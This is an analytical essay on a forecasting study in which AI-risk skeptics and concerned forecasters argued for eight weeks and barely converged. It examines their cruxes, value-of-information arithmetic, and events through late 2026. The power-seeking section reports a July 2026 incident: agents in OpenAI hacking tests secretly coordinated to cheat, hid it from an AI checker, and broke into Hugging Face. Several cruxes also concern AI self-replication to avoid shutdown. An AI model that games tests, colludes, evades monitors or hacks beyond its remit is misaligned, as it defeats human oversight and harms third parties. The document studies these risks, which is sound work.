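Each side summarized the other's case fairly well. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out by 2100, that killing everyone is very hard, and that theoretical arguments deserve limited weight without real-life examples. The concerned participants included all three points in their summary. The skeptics knew that the concerned group saw fast progress, incentives to be careless, and an unsolved technical problem in getting AI to do what people intend. Blake, a skeptic, wrote in the concerned group's voice and complained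 of the skeptics' "smug dismissiveness".

Each side left something out. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noticed that the skeptics' summary of the concerned group's case omitted the first argument on that group's own list, that many things would have to go right for humanity to survive. The omission is important because this argument reverses the skeptics' own main argument. But Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant who gave it in the survey, so perhaps the group had not emphasized it much.

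The concerned group's list did not include the skeptics' claim that 2100 is too soon for AI that could wipe out humanity, though two members of the group mentioned elsewhere in the survey how long the economy might take to absorb AI.

The test was also fairly easy. The researchers judged the match themselves and never asked participants whether the other side had understood them, although some volunteered that it had not. People can list an opponent's arguments correctly without seeing why anyone finds them convincing, and the researchers acknowledge that this deeper understanding may take longer. They describe the evidence against misunderstanding as "strong" in one part of their report and "moderate" in another, and "moderate" seems right.

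Seven of the eleven skeptics said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group, and one was dissatisfied. Six of the eleven concerned participants said they were satisfied or very satisfied with the skeptics, and three were dissatisfied or very dissatisfied.

### Objections to the design

The longest argument on the forum was about how the organizers had chosen the skeptics. A superforecaster who had been in the 2022 tournament, but not in this project, thought the result reflected badly on the case for AI risk. The commenter reasoned that if smart people with good records study a long argument for many hours and still find it weak, others should be slower to trust it. The commenter would have felt quite differently if the superforecasters had raised their forecasts to even 1% or 2%.

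A participant in the project objected that the organizers had picked these superforecasters *because* they disagreed, and that failing to convince them is very different from failing to convince random superforecasters. One of the two domain experts among the skeptics replied that the result was still informative, because the skeptics could have started with low forecasts and raised them by a few points as they found flaws in their early thinking, but they didn't.

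The objection is strong, and how the skeptics were recruited makes it stronger. They had forecast less than 1% in a tournament where they had months to hear the other side. Choosing them was reasonable for a study of why disagreement persists, but it probably selected people whom these arguments do not persuade. The superforecaster's best reply was that the tournament's superforecasters, who were not chosen for skepticism, had not become more worried either. That is true, but they heard the case for worry in much less depth, so neither study shows what a typical superforecaster would conclude after 80 hours on AI risk.

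Recruiting the concerned side through the funder's network made sense because critics of the tournament had complained that its experts could not make the case for AI risk well, and Open Philanthropy's staff knew people who could. But the staff also recommended much of the reading, and one of the three expert sessions was with someone from the foundation, so the skeptics heard the case largely as one intellectual community makes it. People who worry about AI for other reasons, or who build the systems, might have been more or less persuasive.

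One reader suspected that the skeptics had not thought deeply enough about the arguments. Another answered that 80 hours of research and discussion ought to settle that, and the second reader has the better case. However, the concerned participants worked less than half as long and did not get the extra preparation. Some readers of the tournament's results had suspected that it was the *experts* who needed more time with thoughtful critics, and the project tested that much less thoroughly.

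A reader who left several comments thought the definition of catastrophe was too narrow, and expected only about a quarter of the existential catastrophes from AI takeover to meet it. In many of the others, AIs would seize control and perhaps kill billions of people, but they would keep some humans alive and the economy would grow enormously, so the outcome would not count as extinction or as a collapse of population or output. The concerned participant who dropped from 65% to 55% had made much the same distinction.

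The Forecasting Research Institute replied that it had wanted a broader definition, closer to Toby Ord's, but could not find a satisfactory way to specify the loss of humanity's long-term potential. Its concerned advisers had thought that extinction and collapse would cover enough of the risk. It also pointed to a second question, whether AI would cause the deaths of more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The median forecast was 32% in the concerned group and 1% in the skeptical group.

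This reply shows that a large disagreement remains under a looser definition, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because a peaceful takeover would not count under the second question either. At the end of the project, the concerned group's median forecast for existential catastrophe was still 167 times the skeptical group's. For the deaths of 60% of humanity, it was 32 times as high. Changing the question reduced the ratio far more than two months of argument did, although the gap in percentage points was larger on the second question, at 31.

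The study's most serious weakness is that it had no comparison group. Participants on both sides mentioned AI news from those two months. Hinton's warnings helped raise one skeptic's forecast, while the prospect of regulation lowered another's. It is quite possible that similar people on the concerned side would have lowered their forecasts by about as much without joining the discussion.

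## What evidence did each side say would change its mind?

The two sides mostly named different evidence. The concerned group expected to learn most from whether alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, became less worried, while the skeptics expected to learn most from whether superforecasters became more worried. The best question they shared was whether an evaluator would find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown. The answer would probably close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair, one from each side.

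By December 2026, events had in effect settled one of the questions, whether AI would solve one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The typical participant had said that a "yes" would make little or no difference.

### From 250 ideas to 37 questions

Participants suggested cruxes on the forum and on video calls, and the organizers added their own, for a total of about 250. Every two weeks, Rosenberg and colleagues picked about eleven of the most promising, quickly turned them into forecasting questions, and asked participants to spend about ten minutes on each. After three rounds, they had forecasts on 33 questions.

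Participants spent about an hour on each of four more questions, which were worded more carefully. Three of these returned to topics from the quick rounds: whether an evaluator would find dangerous abilities, whether AI would cause two disasters of growing size, and whether the US would adopt a set of AI policies. The fourth asked whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070. All the others resolve by about 2030.

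For every question, participants gave three numbers: their current estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100, the chance that the answer would be "yes", and their estimate of the risk if it was. The organizers did not ask for the risk if the answer was "no". They inferred it, because a person's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates after "yes" and after "no", weighted by how likely each answer is. If *r* is the current risk, *c* the chance of a "yes" and *y* the risk after a "yes", then the risk after a "no" is

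*n* = (*r* − *c* × *y*) / (1 − *c*)

The report's example is an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and that the risk would be 28% if this happened. So her estimate of the risk if it doesn't happen must be (0.20 − 0.35 × 0.28) / 0.65, or 15.7%.

Some people's three forecasts were inconsistent. For example, if an event has a 10% chance of happening and would bring a 50% risk, the overall risk must be at least 5%, so it cannot be 1%. The organizers asked people to fix such answers, then discarded the six sets (out of 647) that were still impossible. They also discarded seven sets that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the event did not happen.

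The same arithmetic limits how much anyone can expect to change their mind. A skeptic whose forecast is 0.1% cannot consistently see more than a 10% chance of it rising above 1%, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. Skeptics therefore had to expect small changes, however open-minded they were.

### How much an answer is worth

A crux can fail to be useful because it would change nothing or because it will almost certainly not happen. The study's first measure, *value of information* (VOI), takes both into account. It is the amount by which a person expects the answer to change their own forecast:

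VOI = *c* × D(*y*, *r*) + (1 − *c*) × D(*n*, *r*)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far a new probability *p* is from an old one *q*:

D(*p*, *q*) = *p* log(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*))

With base-10 logarithms, Alice's numbers work out as follows:

| Answer | Chance | Risk afterwards | Divergence from 20% | Chance × divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
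| Yes | 35% | 28% | 0.0080 | 0.0028 |
| No | 65% | 15.7% | 0.0027 | 0.0017 |

The last column adds up to a VOI of 0.0045. This number is hard to interpret by itself, so Rosenberg and colleagues compared it with the maximum possible VOI for someone who puts the catastrophe at 20%, which is the value of learning for certain whether it will happen. For Alice that maximum is 0.217, so her crux is worth 2.08% of it. Someone at 0.1% is already nearly certain, and their maximum is only 0.0034, so percentages of the maximum are the fairer way to compare the two groups.

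A value of information (VOI) of zero means that learning the answer to a question would not change the person's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, which contains the study's data and code, gives the example of Eve, a skeptic who put the risk at 3%. She gave a 15% chance to both of two things happening: AI being behind at least half of the most expensive cyberattacks, and a cyberattack killing or injuring at least 100 people. If both happened, her estimate would still be 3%.

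The second measure, *value of discrimination* (VOD), is how much two people disagree now minus how much they should expect to disagree once they know the answer. A positive VOD means they should expect to converge, and a negative one means they should expect to move further apart.

The study measures the disagreement between two forecasts *a* and *b* by adding the divergence in both directions, D(*a*, *b*) + D(*b*, *a*). This equals the difference in probability times the difference in log-odds, so it combines the two scales on which people usually measure convergence. The two people may also disagree about how likely a "yes" is, so the study takes the geometric mean of their odds.

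In the report's example, Alice gives AGI a 99% chance and Bob gives it 1%. Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 60% whether or not AGI arrives. Bob puts it at 1% overall, 60% if AGI arrives and 0.4% if it does not. Their disagreement about catastrophe is 1.28 now, and would be zero if AGI arrived and about 1.53 if it did not. Their combined chance of AGI is 50%, so the expected disagreement is about 0.765. The VOD, which is the expected reduction in disagreement, is about 0.52.

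### The best shared crux

The evaluator question was whether ARC Evals or a similar project would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources, and avoid deactivation "in the wild". ARC Evals, now called METR, tests whether advanced AI systems could be dangerous. This question would narrow disagreement the most for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up, about an AI that writes and deploys better AI software without permission, came first for only seven pairs.

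The report illustrates the result with Blake, a skeptic, and Yael, a concerned participant, who were the median pair on this question:

| | Blake | Yael | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| Chance of a "yes" | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk after a "yes" | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| Risk after a "no" | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Their combined chance of a "yes" is about 22%, and their disagreement is expected to fall by 5.35%. Rosenberg and colleagues apply that reduction to the 22.7-point gap and get 21.48 points. Averaging the last two gaps in the table directly gives about 21.7. Either way, the best shared crux in the study is expected to narrow the gap by about one percentage point.

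If AI showed these abilities, Yael would become much more worried and Blake hardly at all, so they would disagree more. Their views would converge only if years passed without AI showing them, which would reassure Yael.

Even this small convergence depends on whose probability of a "yes" one uses. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, so she has no reason to expect convergence. With Blake's 15%, the expected gap falls to about 20.9 points. The crux should narrow the gap only if a "yes" is less likely than Yael thinks.

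Rosenberg and colleagues also calculated how much the skeptics would learn if the concerned group were right about the chance of each crux. On that assumption, the skeptics' median value of information (VOI) for the evaluator question was about 120 times as large. The median skeptic put the chance of a "yes" at 1%, and the median concerned participant put it at 25%, so the concerned group could reasonably think the skeptics were more likely to be surprised than they realized.

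Some people would change their minds much more than Blake or Yael. Gus, a skeptic, would go from 0.5% to 5% after a "yes", because it would mean people were building autonomous systems that are hard to control. Kim, another skeptic, would go from 0.02% to 5%, and called an AI that spreads like a virus "an incredibly scary thing". Five concerned participants would raise their estimates by 5 to 20 percentage points.

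But Ume, who was also in the concerned group, would go from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that a dangerous AI clever enough to pass such a test would probably be clever enough to hide its abilities, so an AI that showed them openly would probably be on our side.

### What would move each group

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the most and least important cruxes, and for several that recent events bear on. "Risk" means the chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100.

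| Crux, by about 2030 | Concerned: chance of "yes" | Concerned: risk if yes / if no | Skeptics: chance of "yes" | Skeptics: risk if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 22.8% | 1% | 1% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% | 6% / 32.4% | 3% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 16.7% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
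| Major powers at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 40% / 18.9% | 2% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Widely accepted theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% / 23.8% | 5% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| AI sways a democratic election on its own initiative | 2% | 20% / 20.9% | 0.3% | 1% / 0.10% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | 10% | 20% / 23.8% | 20% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 65% | 25% / 16% | 70% | 0.12% / 0.12% |
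| AI forecasts better than a team of superforecasters | 33% | 26% / 21% | 19% | 0.20% / 0.10% |
| AI shows it can deceive human experts for a sustained period | 15% | 18% / 21.3% | 5% | 0.22% / 0.10% |
| Developer tries to disable its own power-seeking AI | 30% | 30% / 17.8% | 5% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| US requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% | 21% / 21% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

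These medians can mislead because the median participant may differ from cell to cell, and participants' estimates of the risk also changed during the study. The median skeptic's VOI was zero on the question about a better AI forecaster, even though the table seems to show that such a forecaster would double the skeptics' estimate. For the evaluator question, an appendix gives the typical change after a "yes" as a rise from 0.1% to 0.25% for the skeptics and from 22.9% to 30.5% for the concerned group, which is quite different from what the table suggests.

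Each group would learn most from its own peers. For the concerned group, the question about alignment researchers had the highest value of information (VOI) of any question that resolves by 2030, at 2.43% of the maximum. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered it said it would not affect them at all. Gus, a skeptic, said alignment researchers "seem to think very differently to me", so if they could not convince him now, he saw little reason to follow them later. The question was also the most likely to widen the disagreement between the two groups.

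The most informative question for the skeptics was whether the superforecasters from the 2022 tournament would become much more worried. Its informativeness was 1.15% of the maximum for the skeptics and 0.43% for the concerned group. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants probably saw a change of mind by someone they trusted as a sign that convincing new evidence had appeared, rather than as something to simply copy.

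The other top questions follow from each side's main argument. The concerned group cared whether anyone would solve alignment and whether great powers would go to war. Many skeptics thought killing everyone would be very hard, and their second most informative question was whether top superforecasters would come to expect a technology capable of causing human extinction by 2100.

Six questions had no value to the median person in either group. One was whether US economic growth would speed up. More than half of each group saw no link between faster growth and the risk, partly because the US economy has grown by 4% a year before, for example in the late 1990s. Another was whether AI would write both published review articles and hit apps without human help.

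The question about 15% world growth by 2070 was worth 8.93% of the maximum to the concerned group, more than any question that resolves by 2030. But only ten of the 22 participants said such growth would make catastrophe more likely, while eight said less likely and four said it would make no difference. Vincent, in the concerned group, would raise the forecast of catastrophe to 60%, reasoning that an AI that could transform the economy would have a lot in common with one that could destroy the world. Stella, in the same group, would lower hers to 1%. She pointed out that the question excluded output from AI outside human control, so a "yes" would mean that people had learned to control very powerful systems.

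With only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking could be due to chance. To check, the researchers repeatedly drew new groups of eleven at random from the actual participants. The concerned group's top few questions stayed near the top, and the skeptics' question about superforecasters ranked above each of the others in about 75% of the draws. But the order of most of the skeptics' other questions was largely due to chance.

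### Which cruxes have events settled?

Rosenberg and colleagues expected most of the questions to resolve in 2030. There is no known official ruling on any of them or second survey of the 22 participants. The question about superforecasters' opinions cannot resolve early, because it depends on a survey in 2030. For the others, one can compare the exact wording with events up to early December 2026.

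#### Novel mathematics

The mathematics question was whether AI would be "responsible for" solving the Collatz conjecture, or one of the Millennium Prize Problems, or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's 1900 list. AI would count as responsible if a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers judged that people had found the key pieces of the solution by prompting an AI.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both lists. The proof was 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets computers check each step of an argument, according to Williams (2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers.

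A strict panel might still ask who found the key pieces. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which is probably enough for a "yes". In September, OpenAI had also released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow.

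The skeptics gave this result a 20% chance, and the concerned group gave it 10%. Learning whether it happened had no value to the median skeptic and only 0.29% of the maximum value to the concerned group, whose median risk estimate was slightly lower if it did happen. If participants predicted their own reactions correctly, this major achievement in AI should have left their disagreement roughly unchanged.

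The study's question did not distinguish between an AI proof of a Millennium problem in 2026 and one in 2029. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Someone who expected such a proof eventually might still become more worried because it came so early.

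#### Forecasting and coding

Alexander also writes that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ordinary forecasting questions. The crux depends on a 2030 contest with 100 questions and a team of ten superforecasters, so it is still open, but a "yes" now looks likely.

The answer to the coding question is debatable. The Riemann proof is far longer than 10,000 lines, and Williams thinks it probably contains more Lean code than humans have ever written. The proof checkers accepted all of it. But few ordinary programs come with a checker that can catch every mistake, and one success does not show that AI can do this "reliably". Both groups had expected a "yes", and the answer had no informational value for the median skeptic.

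#### Power-seeking

The two questions about power-seeking are arguable because of an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who co-wrote an independent investigation of the incident, described it in a podcast interview (*Ajeya Cotra*, Patel, 2026). About 1,200 agents found a way to send each other messages and worked together to cheat. They soon had a method that worked, then spent days looking for ways to hide the cheating from the AI they expected to check their work. The agents also broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

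The first of these questions was whether anyone would demonstrate that an AI can deceive human experts for a sustained period. The agents' efforts were sustained, but they were trying to fool an AI checker. The second was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy an AI system that had cost at least $10 million, after it showed power-seeking behavior. The agents hacked on their own initiative, which is on the list of such behavior. It is less clear what counts as disabling the system. Stopping a group of agents is routine, but withdrawing the model that runs them would be a much bigger step.

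Patel published the interview under the line "This might be the clearest warning shot we ever get." The study also included a question about a "warning shot", but it required more than 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days. The July incident was far below either threshold, so the question is still unresolved.

#### The evaluator question and required testing

The best shared crux also seems to be unresolved. It resolves "yes" only if an evaluator concludes that AI can copy itself, gather resources and survive attempts to switch it off. METR's investigation reconstructed what the agents did in July, but did not test whether a model could do all three.

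The question about required testing also seems unresolved, because the US has no general federal rule that developers must test AI systems before deployment. It produced one of the study's largest disagreements about what would happen by 2030, with group medians of 80% and 10%. Yet it was one of the six questions whose answers had no value to the median person on either side for revising their estimate for 2100.

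### When one answer supports both sides

Several skeptics worried that the evaluator question could resolve "yes" even if little had happened. James thought the abilities might appear in a "Yes, but only barely" form. Eve thought safety organizations had strong incentives to announce that a model had technically passed. The wording leaves room for this because an AI might avoid shutdown by renting computers from several cloud companies, so that one copy survives when another goes down, or by breaking into secure private systems, which is much harder.

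The required-testing question has the same problem. In 2023, US regulators already required testing for some medical devices that use AI, so a very literal reader could have answered "yes" before the study began.

Loose wording can also create apparent disagreement. Someone who expects AI to be dangerous will imagine a question resolving "yes" because of something alarming, such as a system that resists a powerful government, while a skeptic will imagine an event that only technically qualifies. They then give different forecasts for the same question, even if they would react identically to the same event. Rosenberg and colleagues list this as a limitation of the study, and it may explain part of the gap between the sides' reactions.

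The July incident shows how hard it can be to agree even after the event, because Cotra's account is consistent with both a worried and a skeptical reading. A worried reader can point out that the agents coordinated, hid what they were doing and attacked another company. A skeptical reader can reply that OpenAI had told them to hack, that perhaps 30% to 40% of the exercises were impossible, and that training had taught the agents to keep trying.

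### How far to trust the conditional forecasts

Participants' answers were sometimes unstable. In ten-minute forecasts, the concerned group's median risk was 37% if AI caused two disasters, the second larger than the first. When the organizers asked again and allowed an hour, the median was 17%, so the disasters now slightly lowered the group's forecast instead of raising it. Individual answers to the second version ranged from 6% to 90%.

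The policy questions are even harder to reconcile. In the quick round, the median skeptic gave a 15% chance that the US would be carrying out at least four of twelve policy ideas by Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy. In the longer round, the median skeptic gave a 50% chance that it would have adopted at least five of the same twelve, although five policies should be less likely than four and the deadline was at most a year later. The concerned group's median fell from 65% to 36%.

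Skill at ordinary forecasting may not carry over to conditional forecasts. Alexander reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters and found them significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions. The result does not show how well the humans in 2023 did, and Rosenberg and colleagues say there is little evidence on how accurate people's conditional forecasts are.

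Even an accurate conditional forecast does not show that the condition causes the outcome. In Alexander's example, a forecast that the economy will be worse if the Democrats win an election could be right simply because a bad economy helps them win. Similarly, the concerned group's median risk was 9% if countries enforced a six-month pause in AI research, and about 22% if they did not. The pause itself might make the world safer, or it might be a sign that governments had become able to cooperate. Rosenberg and colleagues think most participants took such signs into account, so the numbers are a poor guide to which policies would reduce the risk.

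Forecasters also get very little feedback on conditional forecasts. In 2030 they can compare the probability they gave each crux with what happened. But they can't score a forecast of the risk after a great-power war if there is no war, and even if there is one, the question about catastrophe stays open until 2100.

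## Why did eight weeks of argument change so little?

The most likely reason is that the two groups started from very different assumptions about how the world works, and eight weeks of discussion gave them little new evidence about what AI will do. Misunderstanding was probably a minor cause, since each group could summarize the other's case fairly well. The skeptics' low starting forecasts also help explain the result, because someone who starts at 0.1% should not expect to move far. Group loyalty and motivated reasoning may have mattered too, but the project could not measure them.

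### Different time horizons

Some of the disagreement was about when things would go wrong. At a participant's suggestion, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone about a wider list of harms over the next thousand years. The list covered human extinction caused by AI (on purpose, by accident or through human misuse), the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 out of 10. The concerned group's median for at least one of these was 40%, and the skeptics' was 30%. They spread the danger over time very differently:

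| When one of the harms happens | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The skeptics' first three rows add up to almost 40%, not 30%, because each median can come from a different person. So the groups may be even closer than the totals suggest.

The wider list of harms explains more of this agreement than the longer deadline does. For existential catastrophe by 2100, the concerned group's final median was 167 times the skeptics'. For the wider list of harms by the same year, it was less than five times as high.

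The two groups also worried about different harms. The skeptics' median forecast for AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100 was 0.02%, compared with 12% for the other group. But the skeptics were more worried about people misusing AI in a way that makes life much worse, at 4% compared with 2%. The thousand-year totals combine these harms, so they don't show whether the skeptics expect extinction to come later or not at all.

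The groups' different timelines show more clearly in their forecasts of when AI would displace humans as "the primary force that determines what happens in the future". This required AI to have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the eleven skeptics, three of whom answered "never". Someone who expects humans to stay in charge until 2450 has little reason to fear that AI will wipe them out by 2100.

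The skeptics' date is surprising because they were about as sure as the concerned group that AI would outperform humans at nearly all mental work by 2100. They apparently expected humans to remain in charge for centuries after that. In their written explanations and three follow-up calls, they argued that the last few percent of tasks may be the hardest, as with self-driving cars, and that robots will improve more slowly than software. They also thought societies might choose not to use the AI they had built. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

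Concerned participants replied that human-level AI would speed up AI research itself, and that it would not need robots if it could pay, trick or blackmail people. The groups' economic forecasts show how far apart their views were. The median concerned participant gave a 43% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, and the median skeptic gave 2%. The lowest probability from any concerned participant was 15%, still above the highest from any skeptic, 11.2%.

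Timing is therefore part of the explanation, but probably not all of it. In the survey after the 2022 tournament, experts and superforecasters still disagreed by a factor of six when the organizers told them to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070.

### Different views of evidence

The skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long theoretical arguments. Blake told a concerned participant on a call that "whenever theory hits reality, reality usually overwhelms theory". The concerned group started from what happened to other animals, including the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent species arrived.

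Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The skeptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill everyone after humanity had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that humanity would keep surviving alongside something smarter than itself.

Both groups used the past as a guide but picked different parts of it, so the dispute was not simply between history and theory. The concerned group's evidence included the extinction of large mammals, and one of its members lowered a forecast after learning more about how often non-human species died out once humans had appeared.

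Teshi, in the concerned group, said skeptics tended to list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gave a small number. Teshi and others instead listed the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and multiplied those probabilities.

Two people could agree about how reliable every safeguard against catastrophe is and still disagree widely about the risk, if one thinks humanity needs only one safeguard to work and the other thinks it needs all of them. Suppose there are four safeguards, each with an independent 80% chance of working. If one is enough, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If all four are needed, it is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Those estimates are about as far apart as the participants' were.

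Participants argued partly about what an AI would want. Gus, a skeptic, thought an AI's attitude to humans could be anything from benevolence to hatred, and gave a 15% chance that it would seek human extinction. Blake pointed out that people kill the cockroaches in their homes but don't try to hunt down every cockroach on Earth.

Xander, in the concerned group, answered that an AI might kill people without hating them, just because it wanted the materials they depend on. Stella argued that somebody will eventually give a very intelligent system a goal with no upper limit, and that AIs that are safe only because their makers restricted what they can do would probably be unable to stop it. If Stella is right, a single failure could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

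The evidence that deep differences in worldview kept the groups apart is suggestive but limited. Rosenberg and colleagues drew it from participants' comments and calls, and present it as observations rather than a detailed analysis. Three skeptics named the long chain of necessary steps as their main disagreement with the other side. But nobody tested whether the same people would divide the same way over a subject unrelated to AI. The closest thing to a test is the tournament, where people who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about pandemics and nuclear war.

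### Causal beliefs and values

*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026; first released in December 2025) suggests that differences in values account for a small part of the public dispute over AI and extinction. The study used language models to analyze arguments in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which features long interviews with scientists, technology leaders and others.

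The models broke each guest's argument into a conclusion and premises, then sorted the premises into definitions, present or past facts, forecasts, causal claims, and value judgments. They paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one by a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. In each pair whose conclusions conflicted, they looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain even if the speakers settled some other point.

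| Type of root disagreement about existential risk | Share |
|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 25.7% |
| Present or past facts | 19.0% |
| Values | 11.1% |

The computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy are a typical pair. Both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up, and good AI systems to protect people from bad ones. Yampolskiy thinks that systems that keep modifying themselves cannot be made permanently safe, and that there is no second chance after an existential failure. By contrast, about a third of guests' disagreements about AI companions were over values, because people differed on whether a relationship with a machine could be as good as one with a person.

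If opponents mostly agree about present facts, there is little they could look up to settle the argument, which may help explain why eight weeks of discussion achieved so little. Koçak and colleagues cite the 2023 project as independent support for their conclusion that the conflict is not mainly moral. That support is weaker than it sounds, because participants in the project were asked for probabilities, which people's values should not affect.

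The method's five types of premise also leave out disagreement about what counts as good evidence, so the models could easily have missed the difference in worldview that seemed so important in 2023. The analysis covers only the arguments guests made aloud, which may not be why they hold their views. The models probably did at least extract those arguments accurately, since two reviewers checked 200 of them and accepted 196 without reservation.

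### How far a skeptic can expect to move

A small change in a small forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is stubborn. Let *r* be someone's forecast today and *R* their forecast after seeing some future evidence. If their beliefs are consistent, the average of *R* over everything they might learn must equal *r*, just as their estimates after a "yes" and a "no" to a crux must average out to their current one.

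Since a probability can't be negative, Markov's inequality, a basic result in probability theory, limits the chance that *R* will reach any higher level *a*:

P(*R* ≥ *a*) ≤ *r* / *a*

To see why, suppose there is a chance *q* that the forecast ends up at *a* or higher. Those cases add at least *q* × *a* to the average, and the other cases can't subtract anything, so *q* × *a* can't be more than *r*. For a skeptic at 0.1%, the chance of a later forecast of 1% or more is at most 0.1/1, or 10%.

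The same limit applies to the chance that the forecast *ever* reaches 1%, even if it would later fall again. If the skeptic stopped revising the forecast when it first reached 1%, the average final forecast would still have to be 0.1%, so the chance of ever reaching 1% is at most 10%.

| Forecast today | Later forecast | Highest consistent chance of reaching it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% or more | 50% |
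| 0.1% | 1% or more | 10% |
| 0.1% | 20% or more | 0.5% |
| 25% | 1% or less | 76% |

These limits cover everything the skeptic will learn before 2100, and eight weeks of argument is a small part of that. One skeptic did go from 0.4% to 1.1%, but a consistent forecaster starting at 0.4% could have given that rise at most a 36% chance beforehand. The arithmetic doesn't show that the skeptics were open-minded, though, since a stubborn skeptic would also have barely changed their forecast.

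The arithmetic explains much less about the concerned group. The last row of the table applies the same inequality to the chance that *no* catastrophe happens. For someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, that chance is 75% today and would have to rise to 99% for them to agree with the more worried skeptics. They can consistently see up to a 76% chance of that happening one day, so another explanation is needed for why most of the concerned participants stayed well above 10%.

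### Can rational people keep disagreeing?

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, rational people cannot knowingly disagree. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the conditions. Two people must be rational and revise their beliefs by Bayes' rule. They must have the same *priors*, the probabilities they would give before seeing any evidence. Their current probabilities and their rationality must also be *common knowledge*: each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on without end. Then their current probabilities must be equal.

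Suppose Ann puts the risk of catastrophe at 25%, Ben puts it at 0.1%, and both numbers are common knowledge. Ben does not know exactly what evidence Ann has seen. But because her forecast is common knowledge, it must be 25% for any evidence she could have seen that is consistent with what they commonly know. The average over those possibilities is also 25%, so Ann's prior combined with their common knowledge alone must give 25%. By the same reasoning, Ben's prior combined with the same common knowledge must give 0.1%. If they had the same prior, these two numbers would have to be equal, so Ann and Ben can disagree like this only if their priors differ.

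None of the premises fully held in the 2023 project. Participants explained their forecasts to each other on the forum, so the forecasts may have been close to common knowledge. But some people's forecasts were inconsistent, and neither group trusted the other's reasoning enough to give its opinions much weight.

The theorem's assumption of a common prior failed most clearly. Bostrom and colleagues also single it out as the doubtful premise when people apply the theorem to real disagreements. Rosenberg and colleagues concluded that the groups started with different priors and then got little new evidence about AI from "mere discussions and reading comments online".

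People with different priors can still disagree even when they interpret all the evidence identically. Suppose one participant puts the probability of catastrophe at 25% and another at 0.1%, and they see evidence that both consider 1,000 times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. The first should move to 99.7%, but the second only to about 50%. Nothing the participants heard in April and May 2023 was nearly that strong.

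This explanation can be too convenient, since one can blame almost any lasting disagreement on priors. The participants' opening forecasts also weren't priors in Aumann's sense, because many of them had already read and argued about AI for a long time. If each side had known things the other did not, sharing them should have brought the forecasts closer together, but perhaps some of that knowledge was hard to put into words.

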